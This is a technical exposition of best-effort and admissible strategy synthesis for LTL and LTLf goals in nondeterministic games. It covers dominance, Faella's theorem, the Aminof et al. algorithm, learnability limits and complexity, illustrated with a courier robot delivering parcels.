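dead ⊆ zero-value ⊆ non-enforceable.

Every dead state is a zero-value state, because if no continuation satisfies the goal, every strategy has probability 0 of success. No zero-value state is enforceable, because a strategy that enforced the goal would succeed on every run and so have a satisfaction probability of 1.

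Neither inclusion holds in reverse. The good state in the two-action example has value 0 but isn't dead, and the courier's starting point isn't enforceable but has value 0.81. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) similarly notes that in planning, a state that is a dead end even when the planner picks the outcomes is also a dead end in the original problem, but the reverse isn't always true.

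In the game, a measure-zero state counts as pending, because the environment could always choose the lucky outcome. A designer who knows the probabilities can divide the pending states further. If the colleague has a 1% chance of arriving in each minute, a courier that keeps waiting succeeds with probability 1, although it can't enforce the goal. If the chance is unknown, the designer has to leave the state as pending.

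### When the diagnosis is wrong

A verdict of "violated" depends only on the formula and the robot's sensor readings, while the other verdicts also depend on which moves the model contains. If the map omits a back door to room A, the courier will classify the goal as blocked when it isn't. A missing move can only remove paths, so it makes success look less attainable than it is. A move that exists only in the model has the opposite effect.

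Wrongly judging a goal impossible can be worse than wrongly judging it possible. A courier that waits at a door nobody will open loses time, but one that wrongly gives up on room A may turn into corridor X, which makes the goal actually impossible. When the model may be wrong, it makes sense to start with responses that keep the goal achievable, such as delivering to B.

The robot can also watch for evidence against the model. Ferrando and colleagues give their monitor a separate verdict, "rej", for events that the model doesn't allow, since the model's predictions no longer apply after such an event. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) adds a similar verdict for observations that contradict an assumption. In one of its examples, an assumption lets the monitor reach a verdict at time 16, where it could otherwise reach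 none. If the courier has marked door A as permanently shut and then sees somebody walk through it, the program should discard the diagnosis and run the tests again.

Learning agents often have no model to search, so their designers use other methods. In *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025), an agent might have to reach either a magenta region or a place where blue and green overlap, with no guarantee that any such place exists. If it fails to reach a subgoal within a time limit, it marks that route as unsatisfiable and ignores it from then on. This prevents endless searching, but the agent can't tell from a timeout whether the subgoal is impossible or just needs more time. With a ten-minute limit, the courier would give up on room A just before a colleague arrived in the eleventh minute. Learned detectors can make the same kind of error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and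 Recovery* (2023) points out that one existing method classifies some safe states as dead ends because the agent has rarely explored them.

### What experience can establish

More data reduces these errors but can't eliminate them. A single successful delivery to A proves that success was possible, but no number of failures proves that it is impossible. For the goal of staying in a good state for ever, the asymmetry is reversed. One slip under each available action proves that the satisfaction probability is 0, but a slip may take a long time to occur. If an action keeps the agent in the good state with probability 0.999999 per step, the first slip comes after a million steps on average.

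Yang and colleagues turned this difficulty into a proof. They consider two worlds in which an agent has two actions, and each usually leaves the agent where it is. With a small probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a trap. The two worlds differ only in which action does which. Until the agent has seen one of these rare moves, it can't tell the worlds apart, so in at least one of them its chance of settling on a good strategy is no better than a half. The probability of seeing no such move in N trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the probability of a bad result below δ in both worlds, the agent therefore needs

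N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, that is about 2,300 trials if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is a millionth. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues show how to build such a pair of worlds for every formula that can't be decided within a fixed number of steps, so only the remaining formulas can be learned with guarantees. They also tested existing algorithms with p from 0.1 down to 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

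A deadline, such as "deliver both parcels within 200 steps", makes the courier's goal learnable in this sense. Even then, the learned strategy is only guaranteed to be within a chosen margin of the best one. With a margin of 0.01, a learner may treat a state with a 0.005 chance of success as if success were impossible.

Prior knowledge helps more. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without their probabilities, the graph searches above give exact answers. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) uses this fact to turn such goals into a question of reaching certain good states. A lower limit on the positive probabilities is also useful. Suppose door A, if it can open at all, has at least a 1% chance of opening each minute. If it can open, the probability that it stays shut for 459 minutes in a row is below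 1%, so a courier who has seen it stay shut that long has good grounds for giving up.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, rely on a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time. This is the number of steps within which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, settled into a set of states that it can't leave and visited each of them twice. If the designer knows this time, their algorithm comes with a guarantee. If only the smallest positive probability p_min is known, a model with |S| states has a recurrence time of at most

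2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

For 10 states, p_min = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, this limit is about 600 billion steps, although the true time may be far shorter. The algorithm treats an action as leading to success until it has tried that action often enough. It therefore avoids an overcautious detector's error of declaring success impossible from a state for lack of data.

### Which remedies apply

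A best-effort strategy avoids wasting chances of success, so it gives no guidance in a dead state, where no chances remain. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) gives each history the value "win", "pending" or "lose", and allows such a strategy to take any legal action once the goal is unsatisfiable. In a measure-zero state, a best-effort strategy will avoid an action that is certain to rule out success, but it won't prefer a 0.999 chance of keeping success possible to a 0.5 chance, since an opponent could cause a slip under either.

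Environment assumptions only remove behaviours of the environment, so they can't create a satisfying run where none exists. In a measure-zero state, where satisfying runs exist but have probability 0, assuming that the agent never slips would make the goal enforceable, but the agent will eventually slip with probability 1. Ranking failures by how long the agent stayed in the good state distinguishes the two actions. So does Littman and colleagues' geometric variant of LTL, in which operators expire at random.

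| Case | Best-effort strategy | Environment assumption | Ranked failures | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated | No effect | No effect | Can limit further damage | Can stop safely or report |
| Blocked | No effect | No effect unless the model was wrong | Can favour delivering the other parcel | Can ask for a key |
| Measure-zero | Rules out giving up, but ignores the odds | Works only on paper | Can favour lasting longer | Can stop before a costly slip |
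| Pending | Keeps the chance of success open | Can make the goal enforceable | Can decide between equally good strategies | Can ask the colleague to come, or set a limit on waiting |

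## Comparing strategies that cannot guarantee success

A courier outside a shut door cannot make a colleague come and open it, so no strategy guarantees the delivery. Waiting there is still better than driving into corridor X, and a designer can tell this without knowing how likely the colleague is to come. Dominance, a notion from game theory, formalizes this judgement by comparing two strategies against each possible behaviour of the environment separately, so it needs no probabilities.

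### Keep trying or give up

Faella motivates the definition with a game on three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂. The agent's goal is to visit s₀ infinitely often, and play goes as follows:

- At s₀ the agent moves. It can try again by going to s₁, or give up by going to s₂.
- At s₁ the environment moves. It can send the agent back to s₀ or on to s₂.
- Nothing leads out of s₂.

The agent can't force success, because the environment can choose s₂ at the first opportunity, and can still choose it after a thousand returns to s₀. If the environment tosses a fair coin at s₁ instead, this becomes a measure-zero case, because an agent that always tries again has probability 0 of success, the same as one that gives up at once.

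The agent makes decisions only at s₀, so its strategy from there is determined by how many times it tries before giving up. The environment's behaviour is likewise determined by how many times it sends the agent back before choosing s₂. Either number can be infinite, and the agent succeeds only if both are. An agent that never gives up therefore succeeds if the environment always sends it back and fails otherwise, while an agent that gives up after finitely many tries always fails. By this standard, trying for ever is never worse than giving up.

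### Dominance

Let val(σ, τ) be 1 if the run satisfies the goal when the agent follows σ and the environment follows τ, and 0 if it does not. The strategy σ′ dominates σ if

val(σ′, τ) ≥ val(σ, τ) for every τ, and val(σ′, τ) > val(σ, τ) for at least one τ.

A strategy is admissible, or best-effort, if no other strategy dominates it. In Faella's game, trying forever is the only admissible strategy from s₀.

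Suppose the courier has delivered to B and is standing outside room A, whose door is shut. A colleague's behaviour may depend on what the courier does, and the table shows three of the infinitely many possibilities.

| Courier's strategy | Colleague never comes | Colleague comes once the courier has waited at the door for an hour | Colleague comes only after the courier has left |
|---|---|---|---|
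| Drive into corridor X | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Stay at the door | Fails | Delivers | Fails |
| Return to the hall at once and check the door every hour | Fails | Fails | Delivers |

Staying at the door dominates driving into X, and so does checking every hour. Neither of these two dominates the other, because each succeeds in some cases where the other fails. Counting successes would not show which is better, since each succeeds against infinitely many behaviours of the colleague and fails against infinitely many others.

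Comparing strategies that cannot guarantee success matters because the opponent is only a modelling device. In one of Faella's examples, the players are an operating system's scheduler and the applications it serves, and the applications may behave randomly or even helpfully. A model may also give the environment moves that no real environment can make. In both cases, an agent that cannot force a win may still succeed if it keeps trying.

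### What an admissible strategy has to do

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing a strategy with infinitely many others. Faella replaced this comparison with conditions on what a strategy does after each history:

- A strategy is winning if it guarantees success from every state from which the agent can guarantee it.
- A strategy is strongly winning if it guarantees success after every history that it can itself produce and from which the agent can guarantee success.
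- A strategy is cooperatively strongly winning if, after every history that it can produce and from which success is still possible, it succeeds against at least one behaviour of the environment.

Outside the shut door, the courier can't guarantee anything. A strategy that ignores the door even after a colleague has opened it can therefore count as winning there. It isn't strongly winning, because once the door is open the courier can guarantee the delivery. (Assume that a door stays open once somebody has opened it.)

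Strong winning alone is too lenient while the door is still shut. A courier that drives straight into X satisfies it trivially, because the courier never reaches a history from which it could guarantee success. The cooperative condition rules this strategy out, since success was still possible before the courier entered X. But the cooperative condition is also too weak by itself, because it accepts a courier that goes through the open door only if somebody switches on the corridor light, even though the courier could have guaranteed delivery.

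Faella's theorem is that a strategy is admissible exactly when it is both strongly winning and cooperatively strongly winning.

One direction of the proof works by repairing a faulty strategy. Suppose that σ can produce a history h from which the agent could guarantee success, but σ sometimes fails after h. Let σ′ copy σ until h occurs and then switch to a strategy that guarantees success. If h never occurs, the two strategies produce the same run. If h does occur, σ′ always succeeds and σ sometimes fails, so σ′ dominates σ. If σ is instead certain to fail after h although success is still possible, σ′ switches to a strategy that succeeds against at least one behaviour of the environment, and again dominates σ. An admissible strategy must therefore meet both conditions.

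For the other direction, take a strategy σ* that meets both conditions and a rival σ that succeeds against some environment strategy τ where σ* fails. The proof constructs another environment strategy, τ′, against which the results are the other way round:

1. Against τ, the two runs agree up to some history h, where σ and σ* choose different moves.
2. The agent can't guarantee success from h. If it could, σ* would have succeeded, because it is strongly winning. The agent therefore can't guarantee success after the rival's move either.
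3. Success is still possible from h, because the rival achieved it. Since σ* is cooperatively strongly winning, success is also possible after the move that σ* makes.
4. Let τ′ copy τ up to h. If the agent then makes the rival's move, τ′ does whatever defeats σ. If the agent makes the other move, τ′ does whatever allows σ* to succeed.

Against τ′, σ* succeeds and σ fails, so σ doesn't dominate σ*. The last two columns of the courier's table show such a pair of environments. The courier that stays at the door does better with a colleague who rewards waiting, while the one that checks every hour does better with a colleague who comes only after the courier has left.

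### The value of a history

Aminof and colleagues use an equivalent test that gives each history h a value val(h) of +1 if the goal is enforceable from h, 0 if it is pending and −1 if h leads to a dead state.

A strategy also has a value after each history it can produce. The value val(σ, h) is +1 if σ succeeds from h against every behaviour of the environment, −1 if it succeeds against none, and 0 otherwise. The strategy is best-effort exactly when

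val(σ, h) = val(h)

for every history h that σ can produce. At +1 this is the condition for strong winning, and at 0 it is the cooperative one. At −1 the equation holds automatically, because every strategy has the value −1 there.

The test applies to the whole strategy because checking one move at a time could miss a courier that waits in the hall for ever. Each minute of waiting leaves the goal achievable, so the history keeps its value of 0. But a courier that never leaves the hall can't deliver anything, so its strategy has the value −1. For pure prohibitions such as "never spill", checking single moves is enough, because the agent succeeds as long as it never makes a bad one. Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* for games in which all players move at the same time.

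We can also use values to compare two strategies. In *Reactive Synthesis of Dominant Strategies*, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin do this at the histories where the two choose different moves. One strategy does at least as well as the other everywhere if, at each of these histories, its value is at least as high as the other's and the two values are not both 0. If both are 0, each strategy has a chance of success that the other gives up, so neither can dominate.

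### What best effort requires of the courier

While the door to A is shut and a colleague may still come, the courier's history has the value 0. Entering X would lower the value to −1, so no best-effort strategy does so. If the colleague opens the door, the value rises to +1, and from then on the courier must guarantee the delivery. A best-effort courier may still drive ten laps of the hall before going in, provided that it is certain to deliver the parcel afterwards.

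If the door is permanently shut, the value is −1 even though the courier has delivered to B. Entering X and staying out of it are then equally admissible. If the courier still has the parcel for B, best effort doesn't require delivering it either.

In the original building, where a shut door always stays shut, the worst optimal strategy enters X in 19% of runs. It enters X only when the value has already fallen to −1, so it is also a best-effort strategy. Requiring best effort therefore doesn't lower that rate.

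In the building with the colleague, the definition does separate good conduct from bad, and it also supports a standard of blame. De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf*, consider a robot that looks after a plant. If the robot doesn't water the plant and no rain falls, the plant dies. The robot could have prevented this, so it is responsible at least in a weak sense. They call the responsibility inexcusable if the robot could have prevented the outcome with a strategy that dominates the one it chose. Not knowing what the weather would do is then no excuse, because the other strategy was at least as good in any weather.

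By this standard, a courier that drives into X is responsible for the missed delivery if the colleague would have come had the courier waited. If the colleague was never going to come, the courier isn't responsible, since no strategy would have achieved the delivery. Driving into X was still not a best effort, because a designer judges the strategy by all the ways the colleague might have behaved.

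### Admissible strategies and dominant strategies

Dietmar Berwanger introduced admissibility to infinite games on graphs in 2007. *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games* (Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues, 2016) explains that he showed admissible strategies always exist when each player can only win or lose. In these games, any dominated strategy is dominated by an admissible one. A designer can therefore always replace a dominated strategy with a best-effort one that succeeds wherever the old one did.

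This result isn't obvious, because a game with infinitely many strategies could contain an endless series of better and better strategies, with no strategy better than all of them. Brenguier and colleagues show that this does happen when payoffs can be any number. In one of their games, a player scores a point for each visit to a certain state but keeps the points only if it eventually moves to a final state. Making one more visit before stopping is always better, and never stopping scores 0, so no strategy is admissible.

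A dominant strategy meets a higher standard. It succeeds against every behaviour of the environment that any strategy can succeed against, so the agent never has reason to regret its choice. Trying for ever is dominant in Faella's game. Aminof and colleagues give the more practical example of a vacuum cleaner that can clean one of two rooms at each step and must remove dirt in the same step as it appears. The cleaner can't guarantee success, because dirt may appear in both rooms at once. One dominant strategy is to clean room A if dirt has appeared there and room B otherwise. This fails only when both rooms get dirty at once, in which case every strategy would fail.

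Other games have no dominant strategy. Suppose the agent chooses heads or tails and succeeds if the environment then makes the same choice. Choosing heads succeeds against an environment that always plays heads, and choosing tails succeeds against one that always plays tails. Both strategies are therefore best-effort, but neither is dominant.

Aminof and colleagues proved that a dominant strategy exists exactly when, after every history from which the agent could not already enforce the goal, at most one move leaves the goal achievable. At s₀ in Faella's game, trying again is the only move that does. The courier outside the shut door can stay there or go back to the hall for a while, and both moves leave its goal achievable, so it has no dominant strategy.

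The answer changes if the colleague's timetable doesn't depend on the courier. A related notion, remorse-free dominance, compares strategies against fixed sequences of environment moves. A strategy may violate the specification only if no alternative would have satisfied it against the same sequence. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness (Full Version)* (2022) uses this notion for systems of several processes, where individual processes often have no winning strategy. If the colleague opens door A at some time fixed in advance, or never, a courier that stays out of X and keeps checking the door is dominant in this weaker sense, because it succeeds whenever any courier could. Aminof and colleagues consider the restriction to fixed sequences severe, and it would be a poor model of a colleague who notices a robot waiting at the door.

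When a dominant strategy exists, every best-effort strategy is dominant and all of them succeed in the same environments, so the designer can pick any of them. When no dominant strategy exists, choosing between best-effort strategies is "always a gamble", in Aminof and colleagues' words.

### Choosing between gambles

Suppose one colleague passes room A every few minutes and another visits the hall about once a year. Either would open the door for a courier they met, but the courier can wait in only one place. Success is possible in both places, so dominance doesn't rank the two strategies, although anybody who knew the colleagues' habits would wait outside room A. Faella gives a game in which every strategy is admissible but only one achieves the best possible chance of success, one half, against an environment that moves at random.

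The definition leaves some strategies unranked because it does not use probabilities. That is right when the designer has no idea how the colleagues behave, but it discards useful information when the designer has even rough figures. Aminof et al. point out that assumptions limiting the environment's behaviour can settle some of these cases. If one of two strategies succeeds only against behaviour that the assumption excludes, it no longer has any advantage over the other.

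### Effort without a deadline

A best-effort courier can wait forever, and it must not give up for good while a colleague may still come. A strategy that abandons room A after an hour fails if the colleague comes in the second hour. A strategy that does the same for the first hour but then keeps checking succeeds in that case, so it dominates the first. The same argument applies to a limit of a week or a year.

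Adding a smaller, guaranteed payoff doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond admissibility* (Basset, Jecker and colleagues, 2018) analyses the "Help-me?" game. In each round, the player can ask for help or settle for a payoff of 1. If the other player helps, the payoff is 2. If not, the next round begins. A player who asks for ever without getting help receives 0. For the courier, 2 could stand for completing the delivery, 1 for returning the parcel to the mail room, and 0 for standing outside the door for ever.

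Let sₖ be the strategy of asking k times and then settling. Asking once more, sₖ₊₁, gives the same result as sₖ unless help comes at request k + 1, in which case it earns 2 instead of 1. So sₖ₊₁ dominates sₖ for every k, and no strategy that eventually settles is admissible. The only admissible strategy is to ask forever, which risks getting nothing.

Asking forever doesn't dominate any strategy that settles, because each of those does better against someone who never helps. Basset and colleagues conclude that admissibility fails to capture the reasonable behaviour of trying a large but finite number of times. They propose comparing whole increasing sequences of strategies instead. This makes "keep trying for a long time, then settle" a legitimate choice, but the designer still has to decide how long.

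### Effort at any cost

Dominance depends only on whether runs satisfy the formula, so any action that helps satisfy it counts as effort. Suppose the courier can break down door A without fail. Once it has delivered B, it can guarantee success, so its history has value +1. Waiting for a colleague without ever using force has value 0, so it is no longer a best effort. The courier may wait an hour or a week, but it must eventually break down the door if nobody comes.

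Suppose breaking the door might work but is not certain to. If nobody will ever come, every best-effort strategy has to try it, because the courier has no other chance of success. If a colleague might come, the courier can leave the door alone and rely on the colleague.

The designer can add "never break a door" to the goal, and a best-effort courier will then leave the door alone as long as it can still succeed. But the enlarged goal can fail in more ways. If the courier accidentally breaks a glass door on its way through the building, it has permanently violated the formula, and best effort then allows it to break all the others. Adding more prohibitions would cover more of the designer's wishes, but after a single violation none of them would constrain the courier.

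### Giving up a guarantee for a better chance

With a pass-or-fail goal, a best-effort agent never throws away a guarantee, because its strategy must be strongly winning. This protection disappears when the agent also tries to keep its costs down. Muvvala, Ho and Lahijanian (2024), in *Beyond Winning Strategies*, studied games in which a robot has to reach a target at the lowest total cost and never arriving counts as infinitely expensive. One of their examples has three strategies:

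- σ₁ guarantees arrival at a cost of at most 10.
- σ₂ also guarantees arrival at a cost of at most 10, but it costs less than σ₁ if the environment helps.
- σ₃ arrives at a cost of 1 if the environment helps, but might never arrive.

The strategy σ₂ dominates σ₁, so σ₁ isn't admissible even though it always succeeds. But σ₃ is admissible. In a helpful environment it uses less energy than σ₂ ever can, so σ₂ doesn't dominate it. A robot that follows σ₃ gives up guaranteed arrival for a chance to save a few units of energy. For the courier, this would be like leaving a clear ten-minute route for a one-minute shortcut that somebody may block forever.

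Muvvala and colleagues call such strategies over-optimistic and propose admissible winning strategies instead. These are admissible strategies that also guarantee arrival after every history from which the robot can guarantee it. In the example, only σ₂ qualifies. They prove that an admissible winning strategy always exists in the games they study.

A robot that has to reach a target on a grid without meeting another moving agent illustrates the difference between admissible strategies and admissible winning strategies. From one starting position, the robot can guarantee arrival. An admissible winning strategy goes north and keeps that guarantee, but an admissible strategy may go west and lose it. In another scenario, the robot can guarantee arrival only if it has at least 12 units of energy. With 5 units, its only admissible strategies depend on the other agent's cooperation.

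Counting costs can also improve on ordinary best effort. In another example, a robot arm builds an arch from two boxes and a top piece, and a person may keep moving the pieces back. The top piece can be a box or a cylinder, but carrying the cylinder has twice the cost. Best effort allows either, since both keep the goal achievable. A subclass of the admissible strategies minimises the worst-case cost first and then the best-case cost, so it always uses the box.

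The extra condition on admissible winning strategies applies only where the courier robot can guarantee arrival. It changes nothing outside room A, where the robot depends on a colleague. A robot following an admissible winning strategy may still wait for ever, and if the door is permanently shut, the condition places no limits on what the robot does.

### Room for a second criterion

Dominance ranks strategies only partially, which Faella considers useful because it "leaves room for another goal to be pursued". A designer can first require best effort and then choose among the remaining strategies by speed, energy use or the chance of success. For example, the courier could, without weakening any guarantee, wait outside room A instead of in the hall because more colleagues pass room A.

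The order of the two criteria matters because the chance of success against a random environment does not always distinguish guaranteed success from success with probability 1. Faella therefore rejects it as the main criterion. In one of the games, an agent can go straight to its target or pass through a state where the environment could delay it forever. Both routes succeed with probability 1 if the environment moves at random, but only the direct route guarantees success.

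For some applications, Faella suggests strategies that are strongly winning and, where no guarantee is available, have the best chance of winning against a random environment. In the game with s₀, s₁ and s₂, this rule would allow the agent to give up at once, because every strategy has probability 0 of winning. Requiring admissibility first rules out giving up, and the remaining strategies can then be compared by their chance of winning.

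A second criterion can't override the first, however. If the courier can always break down door A, every best-effort strategy eventually does so if nobody comes. A preference for intact doors can only delay the damage, and because the courier can always wait another hour, no best-effort strategy delays it the longest. Once the goal can no longer be achieved, best effort permits any action, and the second criterion alone determines whether the courier enters corridor X.

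## Computing a best-effort strategy

Whether a strategy is best-effort depends on its value after every history it can produce, and a courier that may wait forever can produce infinitely many histories. A program can avoid checking them one by one by solving two finite games, one in which the environment works against the agent and one in which it helps, and combining the solutions.

### Faella's procedure

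For a game on a finite graph, Faella gives three steps:

1. Compute the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can guarantee success, and a strategy that wins from all of them.
2. In each state of that region, delete every agent move except the one this strategy makes.
3. In the graph that remains, compute a strategy that succeeds with the environment's help. A program can do this by letting the agent make the environment's moves too and solving the game again.

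If the goal is to reach a target, steps 1 and 3 can use the backward procedures described earlier for the strong and weak regions. The target states form layer 0, and each round adds a new layer. The program should record the action that qualified each state for its layer, because other actions may keep the run inside the region without bringing it closer to the target. Each action recorded in step 1 leads to a lower layer, so a run from layer 5 reaches the target within five moves. Aminof and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for the ranked instructions in their FONDANT planner. An action recorded in step 3 leads to a lower layer only if the environment helps.

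The deletions in step 2 don't remove any chance of success. If a run that relied on help enters the winning region, the agent can switch to the fixed moves, which are certain to succeed. The whole procedure takes as long as finding a winning strategy, up to a constant factor.

### Goals that need memory

Faella's procedure returns a positional strategy, one whose action depends only on the current state. He proves that this strategy is admissible if the goal meets two conditions:

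- Positional strategies are enough for winning. In every game with this goal, some positional strategy wins from all the winning states.
- The goal is prefix-independent. Adding or removing a finite beginning never changes whether a run satisfies it.

Büchi goals such as "G F charged" meet both conditions. Reaching a target doesn't meet the second, because removing the beginning of a run may remove its only visit to the target. Avoiding a forbidden state doesn't meet it either. The procedure still works for these two goals.

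It can fail for the goal of visiting colour 1 at least twice. Faella's example has six states, of which s₀, s₃ and s₄ have colour 1:

- From s₀ the run goes to s₁.
- At s₁ the agent chooses between s₂ and s₄.
- At s₂ the environment can send the run to s₃, or prevent any further visit to colour 1.
- From s₃ the run goes to s₄, and from s₄ to s₅, where it stays.

If the run began in s₀, it has already visited colour 1 once when it reaches s₁. The agent should then choose s₄, which guarantees the second visit. If the run began in s₁, choosing s₄ would give only one visit, so the agent should choose s₂, which can still succeed if the environment sends the run through s₃ and s₄. The right move at s₁ depends on where the run began, so no positional strategy is admissible.

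In this game, an agent doesn't need memory to guarantee success where possible, because it can always choose s₄. Faella proves that every goal with positional winning strategies also has positional strongly winning ones. The agent needs memory only to keep success possible when it can't guarantee it.

Counting the visits to the state solves the problem, because the goal is then to reach a count of two, and positional strategies are enough for that. In a product model, the automaton similarly tracks the relevant history for any LTLf formula, so the procedure extends to temporal logic.

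### The algorithm for temporal-logic goals

In 2021, Aminof and colleagues published an algorithm that takes two LTLf formulas, a goal φ and an environment assumption E. The agent has to reckon only with environment strategies that guarantee E whatever the agent does. Facts about the world, such as the layout of the building, have to be part of E. The algorithm has seven steps:

1. Build three automata, for ¬E, for E → φ and for E ∧ φ.
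2. Form their product, whose states record the progress of all three formulas.
3. Solve the adversarial game for E → φ. This gives a winning region W and a positional strategy f that wins from every state in it.
4. Compute the region V from which the environment can guarantee the assumption, whatever the agent does.
5. Restrict the environment to moves that keep this guarantee. If the environment makes a move in V after which some response by the agent would lead out of V, redirect that move to a sink, a state with no way out.
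6. Solve the cooperative game for E ∧ φ in the restricted product. This gives a strategy g that succeeds with the environment's help.
7. Return the strategy that follows f in W and g everywhere else.

Once the product exists, solving each game takes time proportional to the product's size. The cooperative game needs only a breadth-first search.

The fifth step prevents the cooperative plan from relying on moves that the environment would never make. Suppose the lift doors move before the courier in each round, and the assumption is that they never close on the courier. If the doors close while the courier is beside them, the assumption holds only if the courier happens not to step in, so doors that guarantee the assumption would stay open. Without the restriction, the search could find a run in which the doors close, the courier stays clear and the lift takes it to its destination.

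The algorithm uses E → φ as the goal only in the adversarial game, where the agent has to cope with every behaviour of the environment. In the cooperative game, it requires both E and φ to hold. If Faella's procedure were run with E → φ as the goal, the cooperative game would count a broken assumption as a success, because the implication is also true when E is false.

For LTL on infinite runs, Aminof and colleagues use the same steps with parity automata. Each state of a parity automaton has a number, and the automaton accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The sink gets an odd number below all the even ones, so any run that enters it fails. Parity games are harder to solve than LTLf games, which can be solved with simple graph searches.

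### Why the result is best-effort

To pass the value test, the strategy must achieve the value of every history it can produce. The product state at the end of each history determines whether the history's value is +1, 0 or −1.

If the state is in W, the value is +1. The strategy f guarantees E → φ, and the environment guarantees E, so φ holds.

If the state is outside W but in the region found by the cooperative game, the value is 0. The agent can't guarantee success, so it only has to succeed against one permitted environment. If the environment makes the moves that g relies on, the run either reaches success under g or enters W, where f takes over and guarantees success.

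In all other states, no permitted environment allows the goal to hold. The value is −1, and every strategy achieves it.

### The courier and the colleague

Suppose door B is open and door A is shut. A colleague may open door A after any of the courier's actions, and an open door stays open. The courier starts in the hall with both parcels, and the hall leads to door A, door B and corridor X. In one action the courier can move to a neighbouring place, wait or deliver a parcel. The designer models these movements directly and makes no further assumption about the colleague, so the restriction in step 5 removes nothing and the algorithm reduces to Faella's procedure.

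Four positions, two states of door A and five automaton states give 40 combinations, of which 27 can occur. They divide as follows:

| Region | States | Chosen move |
|---|---|---|
| Winning (13 states) | Door A open and the corridor rule unbroken | Deliver the remaining parcels by a shortest route |
| Pending (6 states) | At door A | Wait |
| | In the hall, B delivered | Go to door A |
| | In the hall, both parcels on board | Go to either door |
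| | At door B | Deliver the parcel for B, or return to the hall if it has been delivered |
| Dead (8 states) | Corridor rule broken | Whatever the code returns |

The algorithm solves the adversarial game by working backwards from "done". With door A open and both parcels on board, a courier in the hall is in layer 5, because it needs three moves and two deliveries. A state with door A shut and a parcel for A on board never enters the winning region, because the colleague can leave the door shut after every action.

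In the cooperative game, the colleague opens door A when this helps. A courier in the hall with both parcels then needs five actions whichever door it visits first, so the two moves tie. If the program picks door B, the courier delivers that parcel and then goes to wait at door A. If the program picks door A and the door stays shut, the courier waits there, because it can finish in five actions at best by waiting and six by returning to the hall. If the colleague never comes, the courier stays at door A forever, still carrying the parcel for B.

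Both strategies are best-effort because the goal requires both deliveries. So whether room B gets its parcel may depend on the order in which the program lists the actions.

The algorithm of Aminof et al. has the agent follow g outside W, but g gives no route from the eight dead states. If the colleague can't open door A either, only ten states can occur, and all of them, including the start, are dead. The algorithm still returns a strategy for this building, which may send the courier straight into corridor X.

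### Why there is always a strategy

The algorithm always returns a strategy because the regions cover every state and any move is acceptable in the dead regions. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, also prove existence directly from the value test. They start with any strategy and look for a history where the strategy's value is lower than the history's value. From that history on, they replace the strategy with one that achieves the higher value. Repeating this produces a sequence of strategies whose limit passes the test at every history.

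A tool that reports only "unrealisable" discards much of this information. In the building with the colleague, ordinary synthesis finds that the start isn't in the winning region and stops. If it has computed the whole region, it has already found what the courier should do in the 13 winning states, and the colleague could bring the courier into one of them by opening the door. The tool also reports "unrealisable" for the building where door A is permanently shut, where the courier has no chance of succeeding.

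De Giacomo and colleagues illustrate the loss with another arch-building robot, whose blocks a person may move. The person can always take the arch apart, so ordinary synthesis reports failure. In their example of a best-effort run, the robot places two blocks and the person adds a third. The robot then idles for a turn, and the person removes one of its blocks. The robot puts the block back, the person places another, and the robot completes the arch.

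### How hard the problem is

Aminof and colleagues prove that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete for both LTL and LTLf. This means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved in time at most 2^(2^p(n)) for inputs of size n, where p is a polynomial. Ordinary synthesis is also 2EXPTIME-complete, so by this measure finding a best-effort strategy is no harder than ordinary synthesis, which only reports "unrealisable" when no strategy guarantees the goal.

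Computing a best-effort strategy is at least as hard as ordinary synthesis, because whenever a winning strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones. For the upper bound, Aminof and colleagues note that the most natural encoding in Strategy Logic would have given four stacked exponentials. Solving separate games on one product reduced this to two.

The double exponential comes from translating the formula into an automaton. Once the automaton exists, solving the game takes time polynomial in the automaton's size. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2026) report in *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* that the worst case is rare in practice. The courier's formula, for example, has seven subformulas, and 2^(2^7) is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but its automaton has five states.

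A planning domain describes the world through facts that are true or false, such as "door A is open", and lists the agent's actions and the environment's possible reactions. De Giacomo and colleagues prove in their paper on planning domains that best-effort synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the goal but only EXPTIME-complete in the size of the domain. The difference matters because the goal is usually short and the domain large. A domain with n facts has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program can build the state graph directly. If the designer instead writes the domain as an LTLf formula, the automaton may be doubly exponential in the size of the domain as well.

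Their planning algorithm adds two error states to the domain, one for illegal agent actions and one for illegal environment reactions. In the adversarial game, the agent wins by reaching the goal or by forcing the environment into an error. In the cooperative game, it must reach the goal without either side making an error. Two games are enough because the domain already lists the environment's legal reactions, so the algorithm doesn't have to derive them from an assumption. In dead states, the algorithm accepts any legal action, such as driving into corridor X.

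### Symbolic implementations

Listing product states one by one soon becomes impractical. Symbolic methods number the states in binary and represent whole sets of them by Boolean formulas, so a thousand states need only ten variables. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis*, used this approach in a tool called BeSyft. Write Z for the current state, Y for the agent's choice, X for the environment's choice and η(X, Y, Z) for the next state. The formula w describes the winning states found so far, and t pairs them with suitable moves. Both start as the set of goal states, and each round updates them:

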